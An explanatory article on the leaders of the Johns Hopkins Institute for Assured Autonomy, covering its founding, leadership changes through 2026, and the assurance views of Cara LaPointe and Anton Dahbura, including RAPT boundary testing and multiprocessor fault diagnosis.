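# The leaders of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy

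## The institute, its leadership posts and who has held them

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) in Baltimore, Maryland, studies how to make AI-enabled and autonomous systems safe, secure and trustworthy. Johns Hopkins University's Whiting School of Engineering runs it jointly with the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large research laboratory in Laurel, Maryland, that works mainly for the US government. Three people have led the institute since the university funded it in 2020. The founding co-directors were Cara LaPointe, an ocean engineer and former naval officer, and Anton (Tony) Dahbura, a computer scientist who also heads the university's Information Security Institute. Jim Bellingham, who builds robot submarines, became executive director in 2021. LaPointe had left by December 2023, when the US Navy announced her next post.

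### What assured autonomy means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts in its surroundings without a person directing each step. Assured autonomy also requires evidence. In a document on AI safety, the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy defines assurance as "justified confidence that the system will perform as expected". For example, a drone may have landed safely a hundred times only because the weather was good. To have assurance, its operator needs reason to expect that it will also land safely in wind, with a faulty sensor, or under attack.

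LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, write that nobody can yet vouch for autonomous systems in this way. One reason is that engineers often cannot explain models learned from data, or tell where the boundary lies between the conditions in which they work and those in which they fail. Attackers can also make a car's vision software misread a stop sign by adding a few harmless-looking marks. They also count public distrust as a risk, since useful machines may never reach anybody if people refuse to have them around.

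According to the article, an assured system should be safe and reliable outside the laboratory, withstand attack, behave predictably among people and older machines, and benefit all members of society, including the most vulnerable. The IAA organizes its work on these four requirements into three pillars: technology, ecosystem, and policy and governance. The technology pillar covers both safety and resistance to attack. The university says the pillars came out of planning by its senior leadership and APL's.

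The institute's first research projects illustrate each pillar. Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*, published in April 2021, describes ten of these projects.

Technology concerns the machine itself. Updating an autonomous system's software may break something that used to work. To address this, Paul Stankiewicz of APL and Marin Kobilarov of the Whiting School scored two versions of the same software on high-level measures of performance and compared the scores statistically. The comparison shows engineers where the newer version may fail or has lost an ability the older one had.

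The ecosystem pillar covers everything around the machine. For example, a drone that flies perfectly on its own still has to avoid other drones. Lanier Watkins of APL and Louis Whitcomb of the Whiting School simulated traffic control for unmanned aircraft below 400 feet, with algorithms that plan flights, steer around obstacles and detect rogue aircraft.

Policy and governance is about the rules. Driverless cars could become safer and still fail because the public dislikes them or there is no acceptable policy for their use. Tak Igusa of the Whiting School and colleagues at APL and the Bloomberg School of Public Health combined traffic simulations of a Baltimore community with surveys of public opinion, so that policy could develop alongside the cars.

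The pillars overlap, as LaPointe and colleagues acknowledge. They classify a project on robots that respect social boundaries indoors as policy and governance, though a robot navigating a crowded hospital corridor would fit just as well under ecosystem.

### Why there were two co-directors

The most likely reason the institute had two co-directors is that APL and the Whiting School owned it jointly. Each contributed people and resources, and each supplied one director, LaPointe from APL and Dahbura from the Whiting School. The university has operated APL since 1942, and by 2020 the laboratory had an annual budget of more than $1.9 billion and a staff organised around programs for government sponsors. The Whiting School, by contrast, has professors and students and grants degrees. A single director from either organisation would have been an outsider at the other.

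Each of the institute's first ten research projects also had at least one lead investigator from APL and at least one from the Whiting School. David Silberberg, an assistant program manager at APL, oversaw the projects as the institute's research director. Working with both co-directors, he led the university-wide call for proposals and the selection of the ten projects.

### Founding and money

*Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*, a Johns Hopkins APL press release of October 2020, credits the founding vision to one person from each side, Dahbura and John Forte, who was by then a former APL executive. Forte had worked in APL's Homeland Protection Mission Area, which deals with matters such as border security and protecting critical infrastructure. He was also connected to Dahbura outside the IAA, through his seat on the board of advisors of the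 Information Security Institute.

Forte's role is less clear. RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event, lists him as "Founder and Co-Director" of the IAA in an undated speaker biography, *John Forte*. Yet when APL announced Bellingham's appointment in 2021, it wrote that Dahbura and LaPointe had led the institute "since its inception". The biography gives Forte's job as deputy executive of Homeland Protection, and APL announced his promotion to head of that area in May 2019, so the biography describes the time before that. Forte may have been APL's co-director while the institute was mostly a plan, with LaPointe then taking over. That would reconcile the two accounts, though APL doesn't mention such a handover in its announcements.

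The institute's starting date is also unclear. In *Dr. Cara LaPointe*, the trade journalist Peter Donaldson reports that LaPointe was co-director from January 2019, but APL's press releases date the university's commitment of $30 million "to establish" the institute to 2020. Donaldson also reports a 2019 partnership between the IAA and the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, the trade body for makers and users of uncrewed vehicles. A workshop inside Johns Hopkins began the same year and later grew into an international conference on assured autonomy. But APL's announcement of Forte's promotion in May 2019 still described the IAA in the future tense, as an institute that "will focus" on research where autonomous systems meet cybersecurity. The institute seems to have had people and plans in 2019, before it had a budget in 2020.

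The $30 million was the university's own money, from the president's office. The ten projects began in early 2020 and shared $6.5 million over two years. Besides the three already described, they included work on explaining the decisions of deep learning systems, defending against tampering with what a camera sees, and protecting privacy and fairness in medical AI. Yair Amir of the Whiting School and Tamim Sookoor of APL worked on control systems for critical infrastructure. They built a simulated highway network in which one AI program directs the traffic and a second program monitors the first. If the second program detects or predicts a failure, it hands control to a simpler, safer controller until the danger has passed.

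LaPointe and colleagues also set out plans to test such tools outside the laboratory, in demonstrations on autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care.

### The advertisement for an executive director

On 30 October 2020 the university advertised a new post above the existing leadership. The advertisement, Johns Hopkins University's *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* (2020), sets out in detail what the university wanted from the institute's leader.

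The executive director was to set the institute's vision and direction and be responsible for the quality of its theoretical and applied work. The director was also to find new ways for APL and the Whiting School to work with each other and with the rest of the university. The job covered research, education, workforce training, entrepreneurship, and partnerships with government, industry and other universities. The university described the field as the "safety, trust and security" of connected devices, AI, machine learning and robotics as they converge. Forte's speaker biography uses nearly the same phrase, so the founders' idea of the field had apparently survived the change of people at APL.

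The university asked for a director whose record would justify appointment as a tenured full professor, and who had a doctorate in engineering, computer science, statistics, applied mathematics or a subject close to these. Applicants also needed enough financial skill to oversee the institute's budget. The director would continue to teach, including some undergraduate courses. Success for the institute's programs would mean stable funding, research put into use, and effects on policy and practice.

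The Whiting School would employ the director, who would hold appointments at both the school and APL, the institute's two owners. The director would also undergo a government security clearance investigation and have to meet the requirements for access to classified information, including US citizenship. Such a clearance requirement is unusual for a professorship and presumably reflects APL's work for the government, since a director without access to classified material could hardly advise the laboratory on all of its investments in autonomy.

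LaPointe and colleagues describe the co-directors as leading the institute "in its formative stage" while preparing for an executive director to arrive. The advertisement also referred to the institute's "current formative state".

### Changes since 2021

Bellingham was appointed in May 2021, about half a year after the advertisement. Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* lists three roles for him: executive director, research professor of mechanical engineering at the Whiting School, and senior advisor in APL's Asymmetric Operations Sector, which works on national security. He therefore had a position at both the Whiting School and APL, as the advertisement had required. Dahbura and LaPointe stayed on as directors, so the institute had three leaders instead of two. APL did not say how the three would divide the work.

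The advertised professorship followed in November 2021, when Johns Hopkins named Bellingham Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of Exploration Robotics. The title belongs to a university-wide program, supported by a gift from Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, that recruits scholars who work across disciplines. Each holds appointments in at least two departments, divisions or centers, which suits an institute with two owners. In Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*, the provost, Sunil Kumar, welcomed Bellingham to both roles. Although the advertisement had offered the professorship and the directorship together, APL announced them six months apart. Neither announcement mentions tenure, so the advertisement shows what the university offered but not the exact terms Bellingham accepted.

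The three served together for a while. Johns Hopkins APL still described LaPointe as co-director in February 2022, when it announced the conference that had grown out of the 2019 workshop. Dahbura had the same title in a podcast listing dated 21 February 2023, To The Point - Cybersecurity's *Tales of Frogs, Scorpions and AI/ML with Tony Dahbura* (2023).

LaPointe was the first of the three to leave. On 11 December 2023 the Secretary of the Navy, Carlos Del Toro, appointed her the first director of a new Office of Strategic Assessment. The announcement, U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Del Toro Establishes DON Office of Strategic Assessment* (2023), says she came "most recently" from Johns Hopkins, where she "was a founding Co-Director" of the IAA. The past tense shows that she had left that post by then, but the announcement doesn't give the date, and she may have left weeks or months earlier.

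In March 2024, Johns Hopkins APL announced that it had joined a federal consortium on AI safety, with the IAA leading the university's part. It also mentioned that APL's Intelligent Systems Center oversees "APL's IAA activities". Bart Paulhamus was the center's chief. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Intelligent Systems Center*, the center is APL's focal point for research in artificial intelligence, robotics and neuroscience, and is also responsible for the laboratory's AI strategy.

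The announcement does not support reading Paulhamus as LaPointe's successor. APL gave Paulhamus only the title of center chief and called nobody co-director. Overseeing APL's share of the institute is a responsibility inside APL, while a co-director helps to lead the whole institute. There may still have been a reorganisation. In 2022 LaPointe's own program at APL belonged to the Homeland Protection Mission Area, where Forte had also worked, and by March 2024 the center was responsible for APL's part of the IAA. APL did not say when the center took this on, so it may have done so while LaPointe was still there.

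### Who holds the posts now

Bellingham's position is the best documented. Johns Hopkins APL's program for a December 2025 workshop, *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*, lists him as executive director. So does Johns Hopkins Sheridan Libraries' notice of a public talk on 3 March 2026, *How Are Marine Robots Shaping Our Future?* That notice is the latest dated evidence for any of the posts. He is also research director for safety and assurance at the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute.

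Dahbura's current post is less clear. The last dated use of his co-director title is in the February 2023 podcast. In July 2025 the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy called him "IAA's Anton Dahbura" on the social network Bluesky, which shows that he was still connected to the institute but not in what role. The missing title is no sign that he had given up the co-directorship, because the institute used the same form for Bellingham in September 2025, while Bellingham was executive director, and for a researcher, Tinoosh Mohsenin, in November.

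The latest dated evidence about LaPointe's former post as co-director covers her departure and the arrangement under Paulhamus a few months later. APL may have appointed another co-director since, or it may have let the title lapse. The lack of later dated evidence does not establish that the post is vacant.

Speaker biographies are a poor guide to who holds these posts, because organisers tend to leave them online for years without a date. USGIF's *Cara LaPointe*, from a foundation for geospatial intelligence, still lists LaPointe as co-director. CSET's *Cara LaPointe*, from her more recent employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists her as a former co-director. The table below therefore uses dated evidence where available.

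| Post | Holder | Start | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director | Jim Bellingham | May 2021 | In post on 3 March 2026 |
| Co-director, from APL | Cara LaPointe | January 2019, according to Donaldson | In post in February 2022; had left by 11 December 2023 |
| Co-director, from the Whiting School | Anton Dahbura | At the institute's inception, according to APL | In post on 21 February 2023 |
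| "Founder and Co-Director", in the RSA Conference biography | John Forte | Before May 2019 | A former APL executive by October 2020 |
| Research director | David Silberberg | By October 2020 | In post in April 2021 |
| Chief of APL's Intelligent Systems Center, which oversees APL's part of the IAA | Bart Paulhamus | By March 2024 | In post in March 2024 |

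## Cara LaPointe: tools for assurance from design to operation

Cara LaPointe believes that no single technique can make an autonomous system trustworthy and that engineers need many tools, from when they define its requirements until they retire it. She explained this mainly in a 2021 article and in interviews with two trade magazines, while she was the IAA's co-director from APL.

### Career before the institute

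LaPointe comes from a family with several generations in the Navy and took up scuba diving in her early teens. According to the interview by Donaldson, *A question of trust*, she graduated from the US Naval Academy in ocean engineering in 1997 and earned a master's degree in international development at Oxford in 1999. She then served on destroyers in the Pacific. From 2003 to 2009 she studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which awarded her doctorate jointly with the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a marine research center. There she researched how autonomous underwater vehicles navigate and combine readings from several sensors. GPS signals don't reach a vehicle under water, so it has to estimate its position from imperfect measurements.

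Back in the Navy, LaPointe worked on ship design, including how to fit unmanned systems aboard ships. She became deputy technical director of the Littoral Combat Ship program and later chief of staff to the Navy official responsible for unmanned systems. During these years, she pressed the Navy to consider ethics as early as possible when introducing AI.

LaPointe founded a consulting firm, Archytas, in 2018. She also worked at Georgetown University's Beeck Center, where, according to CSET, she drove the development of the Blockchain Ethical Design Framework. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly and that is hard to alter. Seldon describes the framework in *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role* as a guide to using the technology in socially responsible ways. LaPointe then worked at APL, where she also managed the program on intelligent autonomous systems.

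### Baltimore in 2035

LaPointe wrote the 2021 article with Dahbura, the IAA's research director David Silberberg and the APL engineer Amber Mills. It opens with a story about a Baltimore police officer in 2035. A drone delivers goods that his family may want to buy, pills report on his blood pressure, and a driverless bus collects his children. Then gunmen attack the city's main train station. The officer's driverless squad car clears a path through traffic, while an automatic locking system uses camera images to confine the gunmen to one part of the building.

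LaPointe and colleagues then imagine the same day going wrong. The drone mistakes the children's window for the porch and smashes through it. Criminals buy the data from the pills and use it to disrupt the police. The officer forgets that his blood pressure device has expired. The car drives to the wrong place, and the locks trap the victims inside with the gunmen. Or the public distrusts these machines so much that nobody puts them into service.

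These failures have little in common. Better vision software would have saved the window but not prevented the data theft, and solving both problems would not have helped with the expired device. The authors use these differences to argue for four separate requirements (safety, security, predictability among people, and benefit to society) and to claim that no "pixie dust" can make a system trustworthy. The story only illustrates their argument, because the failures are invented and the authors don't estimate how likely each would be.

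They also object to handling such problems one at a time, since a fix in one place can affect another. Locks that respond faster, for example, would confine a gunman sooner but might leave victims less time to get out. LaPointe therefore wants a complete engineering process for systems that learn, one that includes the separate tools.

### Tools for each stage

LaPointe starts with a system's intended users, who won't use it if they don't trust it, however well it works. They also differ in what earns their trust. As a student she lived on Yadua, an island in Fiji, and studied what happened when motorboats gave the islanders easy access to the larger islands. People began to work for cash, which disrupted the customary rules for managing shared resources. The boats worked well, but their effects depended on the islanders' society.

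When engineers set the requirements for a system, before they design anything, one of their most important decisions is whether it must be explainable, meaning that an engineer can follow the reasoning behind its output. LaPointe thinks some systems need this and others don't. For example, a program that recommends medical treatment might need it, while one that adjusts the speed of a drone's rotors might not. Engineers have to decide early because the choice limits which kinds of model they can use.

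The next group of tools checks data. Data may be bad because an attacker has "poisoned" the dataset by planting false examples, or because a sensor works poorly. Developers need to know which, since replacing a sensor won't stop an attacker.

LaPointe told Inside Unmanned Systems, in *Five Good Questions*, that some risk remains even after all this. Many machines degrade gracefully, meaning they get worse gradually and give their operators time to react. AI may instead fail suddenly and completely. She therefore wants monitors, which watch a system while it runs, and governors, which limit what it can do. In the IAA's simulated highway network, for example, a second program can hand control to a simpler one. But such a design needs a safe fallback. A car can often pull over and stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

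The last group of tools manages many systems together, as the IAA's simulated traffic control does for drones. Communication is one of the difficulties. A fleet of underwater vehicles, for example, may have too little bandwidth to share everything its vehicles detect. LaPointe wants designers to work out which data each vehicle needs to send.

The IAA was working toward a roadmap that would list tools from many sources, organized by project phase. LaPointe says people who build autonomous systems often do assurance work without calling it that. The institute asked them what they found hard and used their answers to set its priorities.

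### From the Caribbean to the Arctic

LaPointe's example of a hidden weakness is a system trained on data from the Caribbean and then used in the Arctic, where its training may not suit the conditions. Engineers call this difference between training data and operating conditions distributional shift.

Suppose the system is a robot submarine trained to recognize obstacles from sonar images of open water over sand and coral. It may do very well on new images from the Caribbean because they resemble its training data. But in the Arctic, ice overhead produces echoes unlike any in that data. If the software can only choose among the categories it has learned, it may classify a ridge of ice as open water, even though no part of the submarine has broken and tests in the Caribbean would not have revealed the problem.

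LaPointe says a system should be able to assess during its mission how reliable its interpretation of the situation is. Besides distributional shift, she names two sources of doubt. Data uncertainty comes from poor measurements, such as a blurred sonar image. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the software has learned, for instance because its training data included few examples of some obstacle.

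Her colleagues have worked on calibrating these estimates. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The submarine could then slow down or turn back whenever its reported confidence fell too low.

Distributional shift can also make the confidence estimate wrong. If engineers calibrate the submarine in the Caribbean, a 90% confidence estimate may be much less reliable in the Arctic, where the submarine could assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The engineers would need some Arctic data, or a separate check on whether incoming data resembles the training data. LaPointe doesn't claim to have solved this, and she notes that there may be unusual cases that nobody knows about.

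### How the Range Adversarial Planning Tool works

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which it works safely. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) is one tool for finding the edge of that range. APL developed it with Defense Department money before the IAA had its budget, and LaPointe did not co-write its technical papers. In Donaldson's interview, RAPT is the main example of a tool already in use.

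According to LaPointe, if a system always responds in the same way, a tester can put it into a particular mode and check that it does what it should. This doesn't work for AI in very uncertain conditions, so testers have to judge whether the AI achieves the goal of a whole mission. Because they can run only a few live trials, they need a tool like RAPT to help them choose which ones.

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. RAPT treats the vehicle's software as a black box and models only how the result of a mission depends on the scenario. The paper defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result.

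In their example, a simulated robot submarine has to cross a 2-kilometer area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. The testers vary only the positions of three square obstacles in the area, each 400 meters wide. Each position has two coordinates, so there are six variables. They score each run on whether the submarine reached the goal and whether it reached the recovery point, which gives four possible outcomes. If one obstacle moves slightly, the detour may become too long for the battery and the software may turn the submarine around. The scenarios just before and just after that change lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

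RAPT finds such pairs in four steps:

1. The testers choose which features of the scenario can vary, within what ranges, and how to score the result.
2. RAPT simulates some scenarios and fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process regression, to the scores. For any untried scenario, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
3. RAPT simulates more scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high, then updates the model and repeats the step. If it used uncertainty alone, it would end up sampling the whole space evenly. If it used steepness alone, it would keep returning to boundaries it had already found.
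4. RAPT groups the runs by outcome and looks for pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes. The testers choose live trials from these pairs.

The team tested the search on mathematical problems with known boundaries. In one, the search found nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs an evenly spread sample needed.

Galen Mullins, who led the work on the algorithms, later replaced the statistical model with a faster method and tested it on a simulated submarine mission with 18 variables (*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, 2018). The submarine had to survey several areas and surface to transmit data during a set time window. The search found a pair of scenarios that a tester would be unlikely to think of otherwise. With a longer window, the submarine used up fuel trying to get past some barriers, so it failed its mission but returned safely. With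 a shorter window, it gave up on the barriers sooner and saved enough fuel to complete the mission, but then crossed a forbidden zone on the way home.

In November 2017 the team tested RAPT's predictions on a real vehicle at the Navy's range in Keyport, Washington. They had 120,000 simulated scenarios but could run only 24 tests in the water, so they chose five pairs of scenarios. The tide data they had received bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation. The vehicle still behaved as predicted in two pairs, although bad weather limited the team to a single run of one of them. In another pair the vehicle showed the expected behavior but then took a different route. For the remaining two, the team had to adjust the scenarios by hand before the predicted difference appeared. The boundaries existed, but some were not where the simulation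 had put them. An operating envelope from a simulation therefore needs checking in the real world before anyone relies on it.

RAPT also cannot prove that a vehicle is safe. It tries a sample of scenarios, and a dangerous one may lie between two that it tried. The risk grows with the number of variables. When Mullins went from two variables to three, the faster method needed 12,100 runs to converge, up from 500. RAPT also covers only what the testers thought to vary. If they don't include a failing sensor, the search won't reveal what happens when one fails.

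A boundary also doesn't show how often a vehicle will meet the conditions near it. Other methods address this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of driving simulation, describes *adaptive stress testing*, which looks for failures that are reasonably probable. It also describes methods that estimate the risk with far fewer simulated miles than ordinary random testing would take.

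For LaPointe's purposes, RAPT's most serious limit is that it assumes the software stays the same throughout the tests, which isn't true of systems that keep learning. When Mullins applied it to a vehicle that learned by trial and error, the choice of tests changed what the vehicle learned. Some ways of testing made the vehicle more robust, while others kept its learning from stabilizing. Models that engineers train once and then leave unchanged don't have this problem, but Mullins considers how to test learning systems in general an unsolved question.

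The IAA's contribution to RAPT was to pay for a graphical display that shows engineers where a software update has improved a vehicle's performance and where it hasn't. Scenarios near a boundary are well suited to such comparisons because they are the most sensitive to changes in the software.

### Values, bias and the trolley problem

LaPointe says that people always build values into technology, so a decision is not fair just because an algorithm made it. The worst case, she says, is when people build in values without noticing.

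Training data is one way this happens. Teams at APL and the university looked for bias in images used for facial recognition, and for age and gender bias in health data. They also worked on building datasets that are balanced from the start. LaPointe says engineers can apply the same tool to vehicles, though the ethical concerns vary with the use. For example, a facial recognition system is much more likely to treat people unfairly than an underwater vehicle is.

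LaPointe thinks that with driverless cars, much engineering has to come before the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a runaway vehicle should hit if it can't avoid everyone. People often go straight to that problem when they discuss these cars, but a car can't choose between two pedestrians unless it has reliably detected both.

LaPointe presumably still wants engineers to consider ethics while they build the car. A car that detects some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others is already treating them unfairly, whatever rule it follows in a crash. Her argument doesn't resolve the trolley problem, though. Even a car with perfect perception would need some rule for unavoidable collisions, and she doesn't propose one in the interview.

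LaPointe also thinks about the people who would benefit. One of her colleagues in the Navy's unmanned systems office was legally blind, and a trustworthy driverless car would have given him more freedom.

### What counts as success

LaPointe hopes this work could eventually lead to standards like those for certifying aircraft, but she says a lot of fundamental research has to come first. According to the 2021 article, the field is still trying to agree even on what successful autonomy and assured autonomy are.

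This is a gap in her position. Tools can measure how a system behaves, but people still have to decide how well it must behave. Johns Hopkins APL faced this problem in 2023 with another tool, which scores uncrewed ships on how well they follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Kathryn Lahman, a program manager at APL, said the team was still looking for a threshold that would be acceptable in the field. If no single tool is sufficient, engineers also need a way to tell when they have used enough of them.

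One partial answer is an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The US Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases for testing autonomous systems. It also recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance, which is close to LaPointe's monitors and governors. Military testers are thus adopting much of what she asked for without waiting for a general standard. But the guidebook warns that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

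### The Navy and Georgetown

In December 2023, LaPointe became the Navy's first Director of Strategic Assessment, a much broader job than assuring autonomous systems. The Navy described the office's task as giving the secretary independent, data-driven advice, especially on how to divide money between keeping today's forces ready and modernizing them.

She also led the Naval Strategic Studies Group, a program to train strategists. Its first six members, whom the US Navy introduced in January 2025, included a Marine pilot and a reserve captain who is also a veterinarian. LaPointe said leaders need varied professional backgrounds to draw on when they look for solutions. She had similarly argued at the IAA for combining engineering with social science.

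LaPointe joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as Director of Analysis in fall 2025. According to CSET's *Letter from the Director*, the center used its change in leadership to review its strategy. It is also developing ATLAS, a tool that uses language models to extract information from scientific papers and identify emerging fields.

CSET's *Our Research* lists AI topics for 2026, including distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one, and the opportunities and limits of agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human direction. These are the center's plans and not necessarily LaPointe's own views, but agentic AI is close to her work at the IAA because an AI agent is an autonomous system made of software.

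## Anton Dahbura: from fault-tolerant computers to AI safeguards

Anton Dahbura expects that machine learning will always meet some situations it handles badly, so he wants engineers to put other safeguards around it and governments to regulate its use. He came to AI from fault-tolerant computing, the study of how computer systems keep working when some of their parts fail. He gave the fullest account of his views in a podcast interview in February 2023 and has also commented briefly in the press.

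### Career and the Information Security Institute

Dahbura earned three degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at Johns Hopkins, ending with a doctorate in 1984. According to ScholarLink's *Dr. Anton Dahbura*, he was a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories from 1983 to 1996 and lectured at Princeton. He also directed research at Motorola's center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, though ScholarLink gives no dates. In 1996 he went into business, in printing, professional baseball and commercial real estate.

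The engineering association IEEE made him a fellow in 1997. Its citation, reproduced in the bibliographic entry *Anton Dahbura*, credits him with work on finding faults in machines with many processors, testing whether devices follow a communications protocol, and reconfiguring computer memory.

Johns Hopkins made Dahbura executive director of its Information Security Institute in January 2012. The institute's first executive director was Darren Lacey, according to a speaker biography on the events site BigMarker. Maryland Tech Council's *JHU Information Security Institute* describes the institute as the university's focal point for research and education in information security, assurance and privacy.

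The institute teaches a master's program in cybersecurity, and some of its students hold federal CyberCorps scholarships. The scholarships pay for tuition and living expenses, and in return students work for the government for as many years as their scholarship lasted. The institute also looks for weaknesses in drones. Dahbura described one commercial drone that sent videos and photos to servers in the US or China, depending on where it was flying.

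Dahbura probably still leads the institute. ScholarLink lists him in the post "2012 to present", but the profile is undated. Nobody seems to have checked it carefully, since it includes the admission requirements for a doctorate in pathology. The most recent firmly dated evidence is the 2023 podcast.

### Finding the faulty unit

Dahbura's best-known early work is about computers made of many units that test one another. If a test indicates that a unit has failed, an engineer can't simply trust the result, because the unit that ran the test may be the broken one.

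The engineers Preparata, Metze and Chien set out a model of this problem in 1967. It makes four assumptions:

- Faults are permanent, so a unit does not work in one test and fail in the next.
- A working unit always reports the correct result.
- A faulty unit may report anything, whatever the state of the unit it tests.
- The number of faulty units does not exceed a known limit.

In *Correct Diagnosis of Almost All Faulty Units in a Multiprocessor System*, Thulasiraman, Das and colleagues explain that such a system is *diagnosable* if the test results always identify every faulty unit, as long as the limit holds.

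Suppose there are three units, A, B and C, each of which tests the other two, and at most one is faulty. A and B report each other as sound, and both report C as failed. An engineer can check every possible diagnosis against these four reports:

| Diagnosis | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| No unit is faulty | No. A would be working, so it would have reported C as sound. |
| Only A is faulty | No. B would be working, so it would have reported A as failed. |
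| Only B is faulty | No. A would be working, so it would have reported B as failed. |
| Only C is faulty | Yes. A and B are working, and all four of their reports are correct. |

The engineer didn't need C's reports, because the diagnosis would be the same whether C reported that A, B, both or neither had failed.

The limit on faults is essential, though. If two units could be faulty, A and B might both be broken and wrongly report each other as sound and C as failed, while C correctly reports both as failed. But the units could produce the same reports if only C were broken, so the engineer couldn't tell the two cases apart. Two units would be too few even with a limit of one fault, since each might report the other as failed.

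Checking every possibility is easy with three units, but if up to ten of 100 units may be faulty, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten faulty units. Fujiwara and Kinoshita had shown in *On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis* (1978) that several general versions of the problem belong to a class of problems for which nobody knew a fast method.

In *An O(n^2.5) Fault Identification Algorithm for Diagnosable Systems* (1984), Dahbura and Gerald Masson, a colleague at Johns Hopkins, presented a fast method for identifying faults in diagnosable systems. With *n* units, the running time grows no faster than *n* to the power 2.5. For 100 units, that is about 100,000 steps multiplied by a constant, and doubling the number of units makes the work take at most about six times as long.

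The method relies on pairs of units that can't both be working. In the example, A reported C as failed, so at least one of them is faulty, and the same is true of B and C. An engineer can draw a dot for each unit and a line between the units in each such pair. The faulty units must include at least one end of every line, so they form a *vertex cover*. In the example, C alone covers both lines.

Finding the smallest vertex cover is hard for most large drawings of this kind. Dahbura and Masson proved that diagnosable systems have special properties involving vertex covers and *maximum matchings*, and their algorithm uses these properties to identify the faulty units. A maximum matching is the largest selection of lines in which no two share a dot, and computers can find one quickly.

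The 1984 paper described its method as better than any other then known for diagnosable systems in general. Sullivan (1988), also from Johns Hopkins, published a method that is faster when few faults are allowed, in *A O(t^3+|E|) fault identification algorithm for diagnosable systems*. Its running time grows with the number of tests plus the cube of the fault limit. If constants are ignored, a system with 1,000 units, 5,000 tests and at most five faults takes about 5,000 steps to diagnose, compared with over 30 million for the 1984 method.

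In *Comments on "An O(n^2.5) fault identification algorithm for diagnosable systems"*, Radoytchevsky and Shalaev (1994) questioned the 1984 paper's version of an earlier theorem about which systems are diagnosable. Dahbura and Masson (1995) answered with a one-page response in the same journal. Thulasiraman and colleagues still credited Dahbura and Masson with the algorithm in 1999.

### Why AI will keep making mistakes

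In his interview with To The Point - Cybersecurity, Dahbura called uncertainty one of the biggest underlying problems with machine learning. He gave the example of a program trained on pictures of dogs and cats. If someone shows it a hamster, nothing in its training determines the right output, and the result depends on how the program happened to configure itself.

He thinks driverless cars will always face such cases. Developers can train a car in summer and winter, on city blocks and in parking lots, and it will still encounter something new. He predicted that for the next few decades, reported accidents would result from circumstances nobody had thought to train for, some of them too strange for anyone to have realistically foreseen. He said the technology would not be perfect in our lifetimes.

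Dahbura predicts that errors will continue, but he doesn't say how common they will be. A car that sometimes fails in strange situations could still crash less often than a human driver, a comparison he doesn't make. He also sees benefits in automation. In October 2020 he told Johns Hopkins APL that system failures were getting a lot of attention at a time of remarkable progress. He said automation had made warehouses more reliable and accurate, and machines were performing some surgical procedures with a consistency that people find hard to match. Warehouse operators control most of the conditions, so automated systems there should face fewer surprises than on a public road.

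Dahbura takes aviation as his model for AI. Passengers hardly think about whether a plane will work, because decades of research and investment have gone into many parts that work together. He wants whole systems to be engineered in a similar way wherever lives depend on AI.

### Guardrails, regulation and audits

He proposes pairing machine learning with software that follows explicit rules or the laws of physics. If something crosses the road in front of a driverless car, a learned model may struggle to tell whether it is a boulder or an empty bag, while a physics-based program could tell from how it bounces. The learned model still does most of the driving, and the other software sets safety limits. This would not help in every case, since a box lying still in the road gives no such clue about its weight.

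Dahbura doesn't connect this idea to his work with Masson, but the two are similar. In both cases, engineers make a system more trustworthy by comparing parts that can each be wrong. The old method does not carry over directly because it assumes that a working unit is always right, while a learned model can run exactly as designed and still misjudge a hamster. Three copies of the same model might also make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer. A physics-based program is a more useful check because it is likely to make different mistakes.

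He also wants developers to check what each software update has changed. A program retrained to recognize cats may get worse at recognizing dogs, and a car that handles a curve on its owner's commute every day may fail to handle it after an overnight update. The IAA's project on comparing software versions addresses this problem.

Dahbura argues for regulation because some companies will lack the money, time or knowledge to build AI that people can trust, and their customers may have no way of knowing. People who buy a car can't inspect its design either, but they have some confidence in the process behind it. He wants AI to have similar safeguards.

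A paper by 20 authors, including Dahbura and LaPointe, contains the most specific version of this idea. In *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) argue that existing principles for automated systems are good aspirations but often cost too much to implement and enforce. They propose independent audits with three elements: an advance assessment of risks, a record of how the system operates, and a check that it follows the rules of the place where it is used. For a driverless car, the record could show which version of the software was running when the car missed a curve.

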